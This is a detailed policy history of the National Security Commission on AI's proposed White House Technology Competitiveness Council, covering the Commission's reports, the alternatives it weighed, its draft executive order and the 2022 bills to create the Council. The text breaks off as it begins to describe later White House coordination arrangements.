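# The National Security Commission on AI's Plan for White House Coordination and the National AI Initiative Office

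## The Commission, the White House policy offices and the early reports

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the Commission) was an independent federal commission that advised the US President and Congress on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2018 until it dissolved in October 2021. Its members came to believe that nobody in the White House could weigh the security, economic and scientific sides of a technology question together. They proposed a new body to do this, the Technology Competitiveness Council (the Council), chaired by the Vice President. While they were finishing their work, Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the Initiative Act), which created a more modest body, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office (the Initiative Office), inside the White House science office.

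The Commission came up with the idea of the Council late in its work. For its first year and a half, it said little about how the White House was organized, and most of its proposals on coordination concerned the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

### Mandate, members and reports

Congress created the Commission in section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets military policy. Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill for such a commission in March 2018, as she recalled in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), the printed record of a September 2020 hearing. Congress asked the commissioners to work out how the country could make faster progress in AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" for the sake of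 its security and defense. The preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* lists the topics Congress gave them, including national competitiveness, investment in research, the workforce, international cooperation, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards. This mandate was broad for a national security commission, especially because it covered "associated technologies", which the commissioners took to include 5G networks, quantum computing and biotechnology.

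Congress and the executive branch nominated the commission's 15 members. The chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the vice chairman was Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense. Several others ran or worked for large technology companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Christopher Darby headed In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups for the intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist. The rest came from research institutes, universities and government, including Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, and José-Marie Griffiths, a university president.

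The Commission started work in March 2019. It delivered an initial report in July 2019, an interim report that November, quarterly memos in March and July 2020, a second interim report in October 2020 and the final report in March 2021. It also issued some special papers on COVID-19 during this period. The commissioners thought the technology was moving too fast to give all their advice in one report, and they wanted Congress to have their proposals while it was still writing the year's budget and defense laws. The documents therefore show how their views on organization changed over time.

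### The offices around the President

The Executive Office of the President is the group of staffs and councils that serve the President directly. Six of them are relevant to this report.

| Body | What it does | Legal basis | Who runs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Security Council (NSC) | Advises the President on foreign, military and intelligence policy and brings the departments to a common position | National Security Act of 1947 | The President chairs it; the National Security Advisor directs the staff |
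| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the President on science and technology and coordinates federal research | An act of Congress of 1976 | A director whom the Senate confirms |
| National Science and Technology Council | Brings agency heads and their staffs together on research programs that several agencies share | Executive order of 1993 | The President in form, OSTP in practice |
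| National Economic Council (NEC) | Coordinates domestic and international economic policy | Executive order of 1993 | A director on the White House staff |
| Domestic Policy Council | Coordinates other policy at home, such as health and education | Executive order of 1993 | A director on the White House staff |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Assembles the President's budget and reviews agencies' draft rules and bills | Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, and a reorganization plan of 1970 | A director whom the Senate confirms |

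Congress wrote the NSC, OSTP and OMB into law, so a President can neglect them but cannot abolish them without Congress. The other three rest on orders that President Clinton signed, which any later President can rewrite or revoke. Legal status is a poor guide to influence, though. The NEC has no statutory basis, but its director has often had more influence with the President than the director of OSTP.

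Most of these bodies coordinate through meetings. Staff bring together officials from the departments with a stake in a question and try to settle it. Unresolved questions go to the deputy secretaries, then to the secretaries, and finally to the President. The NSC has the most developed process for escalating disputes this way. OMB needs agreement less because it controls what goes into the budget request, and a department that disagrees must appeal to someone above OMB.

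A White House official's influence depends a good deal on rank. Staff who hold a presidential commission have one of three ranks, from highest to lowest: Assistant to the President, Deputy Assistant and Special Assistant. The National Security Advisor and the director of the NEC are both Assistants to the President. The President appoints them without a Senate vote, they have regular access to the Oval Office, and they can call cabinet secretaries to a meeting with some confidence that the secretaries will come. A lower-ranking official who calls the same meeting may get a department's third-ranking deputy instead. Congress created the post of OSTP director, but each President decides whether the director is also an Assistant to the President. John Holdren had the title under President Obama, and John Marburger did not have it under President George W. Bush. Anyone designing a new technology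 office therefore has to consider what rank its head will hold, because rank determines whether that person meets the National Security Advisor as an equal.

### The interim report of November 2019

NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) gave Congress seven principles and 27 preliminary judgments. The commissioners wrote that they were not yet ready to make final recommendations, suggest major organizational changes or attach dollar figures to a ranking of investments.

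The commissioners called President Trump's February 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI "a sound policy framework". They also approved of OSTP's 2016 strategic plan for AI research, updated in 2019, and of a new method for counting what civilian agencies spend on AI. But they complained that none of the three provided additional money or specified where the government should focus its research for the sake of national security. The Commission considered existing funding small. The request for non-defense AI research was $973 million for fiscal year 2020, and the part for core AI research had grown by less than 2 percent. The commissioners asked for "high-level executive branch coordination" in choosing research priorities but did not name an office to provide it.

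The commissioners also found that key departments had not fully taken up high-level statements about AI, and that critical missions went on without it. The National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Pentagon's own AI strategy had all described AI as transformative, and the Secretary of Defense had made it a leading priority. The Pentagon had, on one estimate, more than 600 AI projects under way, but the military services and agencies ran them under their own policies and budgets, and few grew into established programs. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in June 2018, had a role in coordinating Pentagon AI initiatives with budgets above $15 million. The commissioners concluded that good work at lower levels would achieve little without leadership from the top.

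This diagnosis is plausible, and many officials whom the commissioners interviewed shared it. But nearly all the evidence comes from inside the defense and intelligence agencies. It shows that the Pentagon had trouble carrying out its own strategy. It is much less useful for judging whether the NSC, OSTP and the NEC were failing to work together, which is the problem the Council was later meant to solve.

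That problem appears elsewhere in the interim report. Schmidt and Work wrote in their opening letter of "hard choices between economic and security interests", and the chapter on protecting technology gives an example. Making advanced computer chips requires highly specialized equipment, and about 90 percent of the industry that builds it is in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. NSCAI favored export controls on this equipment to preserve the allies' lead, but warned that controls by the United States alone would hurt American firms and push research abroad without much effect on rivals. Even joint controls, it said, might have to be combined with more federal spending on chip research. Such a decision involves export licenses, negotiations with two allies, company revenues and the research budget, so the NSC, the NEC, OSTP and OMB all have reason to take part in it. The commissioners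 described the trade-off with some care but did not say who in the White House should make the decision.

The commissioners were also considering new ways to organize research. One was a dedicated entity within the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of academic computer science, similar to the National Cancer Institute. Another was a structure like the National Institutes of Health to coordinate research and set standards. A third was an interagency effort modeled on the National Nanotechnology Initiative, in which many agencies keep their own budgets and programs and a small office supports their joint planning. This last model took up only half a sentence of the interim report, but it is closer than anything else there to what Congress enacted a year later. The commissioners added that whatever structures they finally recommended for AI might be extended to related technologies,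 and the Council's remit eventually extended well beyond AI.

### The memos of March and July 2020

The following spring, the Commission began proposing organizational changes, starting with the Pentagon. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) called for a Steering Committee on Emerging Technology, chaired jointly by the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the principal deputy to the Director of National Intelligence, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. Its members would include under secretaries of defense, the vice chiefs of the military services and the heads of the main defense and intelligence AI programs. The committee would review threats from rivals' work in AI, 5G, quantum computing, biotechnology and other fields, choose technologies to address the military's most pressing problems and find money for them, pay for risky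 prototypes, and propose changes to rules that caused delays. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence could set it up by directive, but the commissioners also wanted it in law so that it would survive a change of leadership.

NSCAI had a precedent in mind, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, which was led by holders of the same three posts. The panel oversaw the Pentagon's effort to regain its technological edge from 2014 to 2018. Work was one of its three leaders for much of that time, as Deputy Secretary of Defense. The department's leaders then dissolved the panel and made its work part of implementing the new National Defense Strategy. NSCAI argued that events since had shown the need for such a panel, though it gave no example of a decision that had gone wrong because there was no panel. The same memo proposed that the director of the Joint Artificial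 Intelligence Center report directly to the Secretary of Defense.

A committee like this can move defense money and settle disputes between the military services, but it has no authority over the Commerce Department, the Treasury or the National Science Foundation. It coordinates below the White House level, and the chip-equipment question would have been outside its authority.

The March memo does mention the White House in passages on particular subjects. On microelectronics, the commissioners wrote that the United States had no national strategy to bring the agencies together. They asked Congress to require one within 180 days, with the Defense Department leading the writing. They also wanted a senior panel of the NSC, the NEC, OSTP and the relevant departments to oversee American leadership and competitiveness in the field. The panel would have dealt with only one technology, but it would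 have brought together security, economic and science staffs, as would the Council the Commission proposed seven months later. The reason was also much the same. The government had to promote chip research at home and keep the technology from rivals, and different departments had the means to do each.

Under another proposal, OSTP and the National Science Foundation would lead a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared store of computing power and data for academic researchers who could not afford their own. In a footnote, the commissioners complained that OSTP's breakdown of AI research spending by agency would not appear until the summer of 2020, too late to help Congress much in deciding on funding. They also asked for one senior official to act as the whole government's contact point for work with allies, because even the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of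 five English-speaking countries, had about 200 committees and working groups and no common policy on AI.

The July memo followed the same pattern. The letter that opens NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* summarizes the commissioners' proposals in six areas, and does not list a White House coordinating body among them. The Pentagon was to write a classified technology annex to the National Defense Strategy, which the Steering Committee would see to completion. The State Department was to have a council of its senior leaders on technology and a new bureau for cyberspace and emerging technology. The President was to sign an executive order with four principles for export controls and the screening of foreign investment. One was that the country's efforts to promote and protect technology must form a single strategy. The principle is sensible, but the offices that would have to apply it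 case by case answer to different people.

Four commissioners (Schmidt, Work, Clyburn and Griffiths) appeared before a House Armed Services subcommittee on 17 September 2020. None of them proposed a change to the White House in their spoken testimony. Representative Elissa Slotkin asked what structural change would make the Pentagon take up new technology seriously. Work answered that the Pentagon needed a "strong top-down push" from the Steering Committee and from a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center directly under the Secretary. When the chairman, James Langevin, asked which of their most important recommendations Congress had yet to act on, the commissioners named the workforce, money, the research resource, microelectronics and cooperation with allies.

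Schmidt came closest to the later proposal in an exchange with Representative Rick Larsen, recorded by the House Armed Services Committee. He suggested that Congress find "some mechanism to say where we must lead", starting from a list of technologies, and that some other forum continually review the list. The later proposal made a yearly strategy for critical technologies one of the Council's main tasks.

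The Commission's origins may explain part of this early focus. The armed services committees had created it and shared oversight of it with the intelligence and commerce committees. The yearly defense act was the quickest way to turn its advice into law, and the House had already put 11 provisions based on the March memo into its version of that year's act. In a written answer after the hearing, Work noted that many of the recommendations now went beyond the traditional national security departments and into the jurisdiction of other committees. The Commission's next report was due within weeks.

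- **August 2018:** Congress creates the Commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019.
- **July 2019:** The Commission delivers its initial report.
- **November 2019:** It publishes the interim report and puts off any major organizational proposal.
- **March 2020:** It proposes the Steering Committee on Emerging Technology.
- **July 2020:** It publishes its second quarterly memo.
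- **October 2020:** It proposes the Council in its second interim report.
- **1 January 2021:** The Initiative Act becomes law and provides for the Initiative Office.
- **March 2021:** The Commission publishes its final report.

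## October 2020: why the Commission wanted a new council

The commissioners approved the plan for the Council on 8 October 2020, as Breaking Defense (2020) reported, three weeks after the House hearing. They published it the following week in the Commission's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020). It was one of 66 recommendations and came at the end of a chapter mostly about biotechnology, quantum computing and microelectronics. The presidential election was three weeks away, and Schmidt told reporters that the Commission had released its work to "both political camps", according to Defense One's *66 Ways to Beat China in AI* (2020). The commissioners recommended one design but described several others in some detail, because they saw value in discussing the alternatives publicly.

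### Three offices with a claim to lead

The commissioners thought it had once been easier to say which White House office should lead on technology. Early in the Cold War, the military danger was so great that the NSC could lead. After the Cold War, when conventional threats had receded and free markets looked promising, the NEC could plausibly lead. By 2020, technology was central to military, economic and scientific policy, and the main rival, China, was deeply involved in the American economy. The NSC, the NEC and OSTP therefore each had a fair claim to run a strategy for competing with China in technology.

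Each office also ran its own process for bringing the departments together. The commissioners accepted that each process could produce a recommendation that was sensible from its own point of view, but the three might not fit together. The President and Vice President then had to reconcile them, and people with access to the President could exploit the gaps. Some issues might not belong to any office, and the commissioners gave 5G networks as an example. They based their diagnosis on how the offices were set up, and did not describe a decision about 5G, or about anything else, that had gone wrong for this reason.

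The diagnosis is still reasonable, because the trade-offs are real. The commissioners listed eight, including a version of the chip-export problem from the 2019 interim report and how to keep research open while closing the loopholes that foreign competitors use. An export control official and a science adviser will disagree on both, each with good reasons.

Three premises led the commissioners from this diagnosis to their recommendation:

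1. Only the White House can deal with domestic and foreign policy together. The Treasury and the Commerce Department work on both, but only in narrow sectors.
2. Only the President, or the Vice President in the President's place, can settle a dispute among departments. An Assistant to the President could do it in theory, but few cabinet secretaries would accept the outcome.
3. Below the President, power belongs to whoever sets the agenda and drafts the options. Any of the existing staffs could in theory do this neutrally. In practice each gives more weight to the concerns of its own office and of the industries and interest groups it deals with.

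The premise about command is overstated for the Vice President, because the Constitution gives the office no authority over the departments. A Vice President can overrule a cabinet secretary only because the secretary expects the President to back the ruling, and the National Security Advisor's influence works the same way. The Vice President does have some advantages, such as a higher rank and an elected office from which the President cannot dismiss them, but the difference is one of degree.

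### Strengthening the NSC or the NEC

The solution the commissioners called "obvious" was for the President to pick one of the existing offices, give it more people and resources, and make the rest of the government accept its lead. They considered this for each office in turn.

The NSC had the largest staff, long experience of getting the whole government to act, and control over discussions of export controls and sanctions. The commissioners thought it was the only one of the three that worked as its mandate described. A new deputy national security advisor for emerging technology could convene the departments' deputy secretaries, with up to 15 people in support. The same person could hold a senior post at OSTP and so draw on its technical staff.

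Their main objection was that a competitiveness strategy involves domestic choices that the NSC has neither the expertise nor the political role to make. The NSC had never driven economic policy, they wrote, even with a large directorate for international economics. They expected it to favor military research over other research and to put protecting technology ahead of scientific collaboration and trade. The National Security Advisor was also busy, and technology would probably become one of many tasks.

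The NEC had strong ties to industry and was the best placed of the three to judge how far the government should intervene in the economy. The commissioners also valued it as a check on treating all innovation as a security matter. But they wrote that it had historically favored free trade and light regulation and might not adapt to a larger role for the government. Its formal process for convening cabinet secretaries also did not work in practice.

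The commissioners' weakest objections are those to the NEC. A President who wants more intervention can replace the NEC's director with somebody who agrees. The NEC's lack of a process is also easier to fix than the lack of a mandate would be.

### Strengthening OSTP

The commissioners wrote that OSTP could lead if the main problem was sustaining federal investment in research over the long term. Congress had already given it much of that job by statute. It oversaw policies on AI, advanced manufacturing and nanotechnology, could lead scientific partnerships with other countries, and had contacts in universities and technology companies. It also ran a joint committee on research environments, which worked to protect American research from foreign threats. With OSTP in charge, basic research would be a primary concern in White House discussions.

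The commissioners noted that OSTP did not always use its power to convene the departments through the National Science and Technology Council, and thought clearer direction from the President would help. One of OSTP's associate directors could also hold deputy posts at the NSC and the NEC, which would connect the three staffs.

One of the commissioners' two main objections was OSTP's focus on research and development. They thought the government also needed export controls, investment screening, tax incentives and subsidies for expensive industries such as microelectronics, and OSTP had little to do with any of these. They added that federal money drove less of the progress in emerging technology than it once had, so coordinating with private companies and regulating them would matter more. The departments, the NEC, the NSC and the Domestic Policy Council handled both.

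The other objection was that OSTP mostly gave advice. Its role in economic policy was even weaker than the NSC's. In national security, it either gave advice or dealt with other countries on narrow technical subjects. Its security experts understood the technology but not the strategy, and they worked largely apart from the NSC's main efforts. Putting OSTP in charge would mean giving it daily operational duties it had never had.

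Sargent and Shea (2019), in their Congressional Research Service report *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, provide a good deal of support for this second objection. The director of OSTP has no direct authority over the agencies or OMB. Each year OSTP and OMB write a joint memorandum on research priorities, and OSTP advises agencies as they prepare their budgets, but it does not review their proposals before OMB receives them. OSTP then helps OMB examine the proposals. The President, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices. The President and cabinet-level officials rarely attend meetings of the National Science and Technology Council. OSTP had 58 people in April 2019, of whom 33 were fellows or on loan from other institutions.

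The commissioners did not mention a precedent in their case for the Council. The America COMPETES Act of 2007 called for a President's Council on Innovation and Competitiveness and let the President either create one or give the job to an existing body. President George W. Bush gave it to the technology committee of the National Science and Technology Council. OSTP told Sargent and Shea in September 2019 that the committee still had this role. If so, OSTP had nominally been running a competitiveness council for more than a decade when the commissioners judged that nobody was in charge of competitiveness.

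But the commissioners also weakened their argument by wrongly stating that an Assistant to the President led each of the three offices and that each office had the necessary leadership rank. Kelvin Droegemeier, who became director of OSTP in January 2019, did not have that title in October 2019 and still lacked it in March 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's updated *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020). Some of the weakness that the commissioners attributed to OSTP's mission may therefore have come from its director's rank, which the President could have raised. OSTP's influence under Holdren, who did have the title, would have been a fairer test. A higher rank would not have given OSTP a say in export controls, but it would have helped the director get a hearing from the people who did have a say.

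### The Council and the Vice President

The commissioners concluded that strengthening any one of the three offices would diminish the other two and still leave all three with almost identical structures and different priorities. They proposed a Council that would treat economics, technology and security as equally important and balance them case by case, within one overall strategy. The three offices would keep their own processes but give up parts of their portfolios.

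The Council would have 12 regular members besides its chair. Six would come from the Executive Office of the President: the chief of staff, the National Security Advisor, the directors of the NEC, OSTP and OMB, and the US Trade Representative. The others would be the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of State, Defense, the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security. The chair could invite others, such as the director of the National Science Foundation. The Energy Department would not be a regular member, although it owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Nor would the Domestic Policy Council, which the commissioners credited with leading on immigration and education, two policy areas that largely determine how much technical talent the country has.

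The commissioners wanted the Vice President to chair the council, following the model of the National Space Council, which Vice President Mike Pence led at the time. Schmidt told reporters that he had learned "it really matters how high you are in the organization", Defense One reported. The commissioners argued that a Vice President could direct both Assistants to the President and cabinet secretaries, and could judge the politics of a decision. Giving the Vice President the job would also show the departments that the President took the subject seriously.

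The Space Council's history offers mixed support for copying it. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Space Council* (2016) describes two earlier versions. Under Vice President Lyndon Johnson, the first produced an influential memorandum in 1961 that called for a Moon landing, but the council was never again the President's main source of advice on space. The Nixon administration disbanded it in 1973. The second, under Vice President Dan Quayle from 1989 to 1993, was very active in civilian space policy and helped to replace the head of NASA, but had less influence on military space programs. In 1998 an assistant secretary of the Air Force said that it had provided a forum for discussion but had not solved the fundamental problem that each agency had its own funding and jurisdiction. The proposed Council would have faced the same problem with many more agencies.

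The second version stopped work when President Clinton took office, although the law authorizing it remained in force. An article in Sky & Telescope attributes this to the new administration's desire for change rather than to a judgment that the council had failed.

### Who would do the daily work

A Vice President cannot run a council day to day, so the commissioners wanted an Assistant to the President for Emerging Technology to prepare its papers and meetings and to resolve most disputes before they reached the chair. This person would need close ties to the President and to technology companies, and an understanding of how government works. The commissioners insisted on the rank because they expected the other Assistants to the President to override anyone without it, so that every disagreement would go to the Vice President or the President.

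The commissioners also considered two weaker versions of the post. The first was an executive secretary without a presidential commission, who would organize the work on the Vice President's behalf. The heads of the NSC staff, the NEC and OSTP would keep their direct access to the chair, and the White House would avoid adding another powerful official who might try to expand their own authority. The second was a coordinator at deputy level, who would hold posts in the NSC, OSTP and the NEC at once and could run meetings of the departments' deputies. The commissioners noted that this coordinator could work without a Council by sending recommendations through one of the existing offices. They did not discuss the risk that the Senate could hold up the appointment, since the OSTP post they had in mind, associate director, requires Senate confirmation.

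The size of the staff mattered as much as the rank of its head. A staff of fewer than five would handle papers, prepare meetings and direct the NSC, NEC and OSTP staffs, which would do most of the work. A staff of fewer than 15, drawn from those three offices and from new appointees, could call its own meetings with the departments, set the agenda, do its own analysis and see that decisions were carried out. The commissioners did not choose between the two options.

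This is a serious omission, because their own premise about agendas supports the larger staff. A Council with fewer than five people would depend on options drafted by the same staffs whose bias was a reason for creating it. A staff of close to 15 could draft its own options, but the Council would then be a fourth center of power in the White House, with its own interests to defend. Its head would also be chosen partly for ties to the technology industry, so there is no reason to assume that this staff would be neutral.

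The commissioners' last option was to appoint the Assistant to the President without creating a Council. This technology envoy could attend any White House meeting, advise the President and the heads of the other offices, and spot problems that fell between those offices. The post would cost little and involve no staff to manage. But an envoy who cannot call meetings depends entirely on personal relationships, and colleagues can quickly sideline one who seems to have lost influence with the President. The commissioners also listed the envoy's freedom to bypass broken processes as an advantage, although they wanted the Council's leaders to stop people from doing this.

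### Would the other offices ignore the Council?

The commissioners' strongest argument against strengthening an existing office was that the other offices would ignore it. If OSTP set up a body to coordinate export controls, for example, the NSC would regard export controls as its own core business and carry on as before. The Council would avoid part of this problem because it would belong to none of the three offices and their heads would all sit on it. Its chair would outrank them, so the National Security Advisor would not have to take direction from an equal.

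Under the October proposal, the three offices would keep their core missions and their heads would still have access to the President. A National Security Advisor who lost an argument about chip exports in the Council could raise it again with the President. The commissioners wrote that the offices "must cede" parts of their portfolios, but did not say which parts or what would happen if they refused. They had also warned that taking authority away from existing bodies would probably add a layer with the same deficiencies. That warning applies to the Council too, since it would be a new layer and would need the older offices to give up some authority. The proposal also gave the Council no power to change an agency's budget request, although the OMB director would be a member.

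The commissioners conceded much of this. They called the President's determination to use the Council "the prerequisite for success". They also wrote that the Vice President would need a more substantial executive role than many had held, and that not all of them would have wanted it or been able to fill it. But a President that determined could also make the departments follow the NSC or a higher-ranking director of OSTP. The better argument for the Council is that it would give the three points of view equal standing from the start and save the President from hearing every dispute. Those are advantages, but they do not show that an existing office could never have led.

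The Space Council's later history shows how much depends on the Vice President. President Trump revived the council in 2017 and President Biden kept it, but Trump revoked the order behind it in December 2025. *New Trump space policy sets 2028 deadline for Moon base* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reported that officials and people in the industry had said Vice President JD Vance, unlike Pence, had little interest in space and did not want to be chair. The revoking order, *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (Federal Register, 2025), made the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology responsible for coordinating the new space policy and put the National Security Advisor in charge of the security strategy. The Assistant, Michael Kratsios, was also the director of OSTP.

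## The Council in the March 2021 final report, and what became of it

When the Commission published its final report in March 2021, Joe Biden had been President for about six weeks. The commissioners presented only the Council, leaving out the several alternatives they had described in October, and attached a draft executive order for the President to sign.

### The argument in Chapter 9

The proposal opens the second half of the report, which covers technology competition with China. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the Commission's summary of the chapter, puts the United States generally ahead of China in AI but gives China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it within a decade. The commissioners described American policy as separate activities with no strategy behind them. They complained that the government championed AI in speeches but spent little on it. Federal research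 funding of all kinds had fallen from a peak of more than 2 percent of GDP in the 1970s to 0.7 percent in 2018. These figures support a larger research budget more than a new council, especially one with no control over the budget.

The commissioners' account of the White House offices had hardly changed since October. They added a ninth trade-off to the eight they had listed then: how to make allies less dependent on China's digital technology. They also answered the objection that a government technology strategy would amount to economic planning. They wrote that they wanted a better balance between government, industry and universities, not "a state-directed economy, a five-year plan" or China's fusion of civilian and military industry. This is fair as far as the Council's own powers go, since it could not spend money on industry or regulate companies. But the Council was also supposed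 to recommend incentives for particular industries, which most economists would call industrial policy.

Most of this was already in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), which dates from January. In October, the commissioners had called the head of the Council's staff the Assistant to the President for Emerging Technology. By January they had changed the title to Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness, without explaining why. The new title matched the Council's name and avoided confusion with the deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology, a post Biden was then creating on the NSC staff. The January chapter described the Council's members only as the usual mix of White House leaders and cabinet secretaries. A new list of members came with the draft order in March.

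The chapter's other main proposal was a regular science and technology dialogue with China. The two governments would use it to look for joint work on problems such as climate change and to raise complaints about data, supply chains and intellectual property. The commissioners wanted the State Department to lead it in close coordination with OSTP, and gave the Council no role. That is odd, because such talks involve the same mix of security, commerce and science that the commissioners thought no existing office could handle.

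### Members, chair and staff

The draft order is an annex to the Commission's blueprint for carrying out the chapter, also titled *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*. It names 16 members:

- the Vice President, as chair
- the secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and the Attorney General
- the director of OMB and the US Trade Representative
- the Assistants to the President for Technology Competitiveness, National Security Affairs, Science and Technology, Economic Policy, and Domestic Policy
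- the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff

The Vice President could add the heads of other agencies and other senior White House officials.

The final report added the Attorney General, the Energy Secretary, the domestic policy adviser, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Council's own staff to the membership proposed in October. It dropped the Director of National Intelligence and the White House chief of staff. Adding Energy and domestic policy corrected two obvious gaps. The commissioners gave no reason for either removal. Dropping the chief of staff mattered more than dropping the Director of National Intelligence, because the chief of staff controls much of what reaches the President.

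A smaller change could have hurt OSTP. The October version gave OSTP's director a seat on the Council, but the March report gave that seat to the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. If a President had withheld that title from the director, as Trump did from Kelvin Droegemeier, OSTP would have needed an invitation from the Vice President to attend.

The chair's main power was over the agenda, and the commissioners' own reasoning about agendas implies that this power was considerable. The Vice President, or the Assistant for Technology Competitiveness at the Vice President's direction, would call and preside over meetings and decide what they discussed. The Vice President could also set up committees and working groups, ask agency heads for information, and ask member agencies to lend staff and office support.

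The commissioners had argued for a Vice President as chair because cabinet secretaries would not accept a ruling from anyone lower. But the order did not authorize the Vice President to settle disputes between departments. As chair, the Vice President would report the Council's recommendations to the President, who would decide. The Vice President might still have been able to settle disputes informally if the President backed it.

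Members could also send a substitute, who only had to be "senior-level" and a full-time federal employee. Cabinet members already sent substitutes to the National Science and Technology Council. A Vice President might have made them feel obliged to attend in person, at least for the first few meetings.

Like the October proposal, the order did not specify the size of the staff. The Office of Administration, which handles personnel and money for the Executive Office of the President, would provide staff and funds as far as appropriations allowed.

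### The functions and the yearly strategy

The Council would have five functions. It would advise the President on technology policy, write the National Technology Strategy and oversee how agencies carried it out, and provide a forum for balancing security, economic and technological interests. It would also coordinate policies across departments, so that measures to promote American technology were consistent with measures to protect it, and "synchronize budgets and strategies" in consultation with the director of OMB.

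The strategy was the most concrete of these tasks. The first would be due within a year of the order, with a new one every year after that. Each would contain nine elements:

1. an assessment of how well the government was preserving American leadership and preventing rivals from gaining a military or economic advantage
2. a review of existing technology policy, including long-range goals
3. an analysis of technology trends and of how American industries compared with those of rivals
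4. the sectors most important to innovation in the long run, from design and manufacturing to supply chains and markets
5. domestic incentives, including for expensive industries that national security requires
6. export controls, investment screening and counterintelligence to protect the lead of the United States and its allies
7. priorities for domestic research, with funding where private companies do not invest
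8. programs to develop talent and to help the government recruit and keep it
9. international partnerships for research, new markets and shared values

The fifth and sixth elements would have required the Council to consider subsidies and export controls in the same document. Someone writing about chip equipment, for example, would have had to explain how much research money should accompany a restriction on sales. In July 2020 the commissioners had asked for a single strategy covering promotion and protection but had not said who would write it. The final report gave that job to the Council.

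The list does less to make the Council set priorities. None of the nine elements requires a cost estimate or a ranking of technologies, and the order does not define which technologies count as critical. A strategy could satisfy every item by describing everything as a priority. The Council would have submitted the strategy only to the President, and Congress, which appropriates the money, would have had no right to see it.

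An outside advisory committee would support the Council. The President would appoint up to 16 unpaid members with experience in national security, the economy or technology, and the Assistant for Technology Competitiveness would co-chair it with one of the non-federal members. The committee would expire after two years unless the President extended it, as is usual for federal advisory committees. It was a sensible addition because companies and universities have much of the relevant knowledge, but it would also have given some of those companies a way to influence export controls and subsidies that affected them.

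### The limits written into the order

The draft order says the Council's creation and operation "shall not interfere with existing lines of authority" in the departments. The Commerce Department would still issue export licenses, and the Treasury would still chair the committee that screens foreign investment. The order would also preserve OMB's functions in budgets and legislation. Presidents put that clause into most executive orders, but it limited the Council's power over budgets. The Council could tell the President that a department was neglecting the strategy, but OMB would decide, subject to appeal, whether to change that department's budget request.

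The clause on the NSC was more specific. On matters "relating primarily to national security", the Council would work with the NSC through the deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology, and the two bodies would draw up procedures that respected the NSC's legal responsibilities. The order did not say who would decide whether a matter was primarily about national security. The NSC staff could reasonably have claimed chip exports, 5G networks and most of the policy on China, and the Council would then have had to negotiate over the subjects the commissioners wanted it to handle. In October the commissioners had predicted that the NSC would ignore any other office's coordination of export controls, and their order now gave it grounds for doing so.

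Some of this caution was unavoidable, because the NSC's role and many of the departments' powers come from acts of Congress, which an executive order cannot override. The clause also required only agreed procedures, so a Vice President with the President's support could have insisted on hearing export cases in the Council. Robert Work's argument for the Council did not require it to take over the departments' powers either. He told reporters in October 2020 that the country needed "good government oversight and direction" in its competition with China, according to Breaking Defense, and the Council could have provided some direction through its agenda and strategy. But the October proposal had said that the NSC, the NEC and OSTP must give up parts of their portfolios, and the draft order took nothing away from them.

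### The bills of 2022

Congress could have removed some of these limits. In June 2022 Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced *H. R. 8027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022), a bill to create the Council by statute. His cosponsors were Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and the Democrats Conor Lamb of Pennsylvania and Salud Carbajal of California. *Lawmakers propose Technology Competitiveness Council to champion US innovation* (Albon, 2022) reported that the sponsors were responding to the Commission's final report. Their bill copied most of the draft order, including its 16 members, five functions and nine elements.

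The changes mostly made the Council stronger. The sponsors left out the clauses on existing lines of authority and OMB's functions. They also dropped the general permission for members to send substitutes and made the Vice President responsible for presiding, with no option to delegate this to the Assistant. The Council still had to act consistently with the NSC's responsibilities, but the bill did not name a deputy national security advisor as the channel. It authorized no specific amount of money, and the strategy would still go only to the President.

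Bacon praised the Council's ability to "foster innovation between the federal government and the private sector", but his bill omitted the advisory committee, the only part of the draft order that gave people outside government a regular role.

Albon also reported that the Pentagon was writing its own science and technology strategy under Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering, and had not announced a completion date. The Council's strategy would have covered many of the same subjects. Neither the bill nor the draft order specified which strategy would prevail if the two conflicted.

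The House referred the bill to its science committee. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *To establish within the Executive Office of the President a Technology Competitiveness Council*, lists the bill's introduction as the only action on it. In July 2022 Bacon tried again with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-54*, which would have created the Council through the annual defense bill. Previous defense bills had enacted many of the Commission's earlier proposals, but Congress did not create the Council.

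By then the Commission no longer existed and could not lobby for it. Schmidt became chair of a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), and Work joined its board. SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, published in 2022, drew on 26 panel meetings and four board meetings with more than 225 experts. SCSP wanted to help the nation "organize to win", much as the Commission had, but it did not have the Commission's mandate from Congress.

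### White House coordination from Biden to Trump

Biden never signed the draft order. He and President Trump used several narrower arrangements instead:

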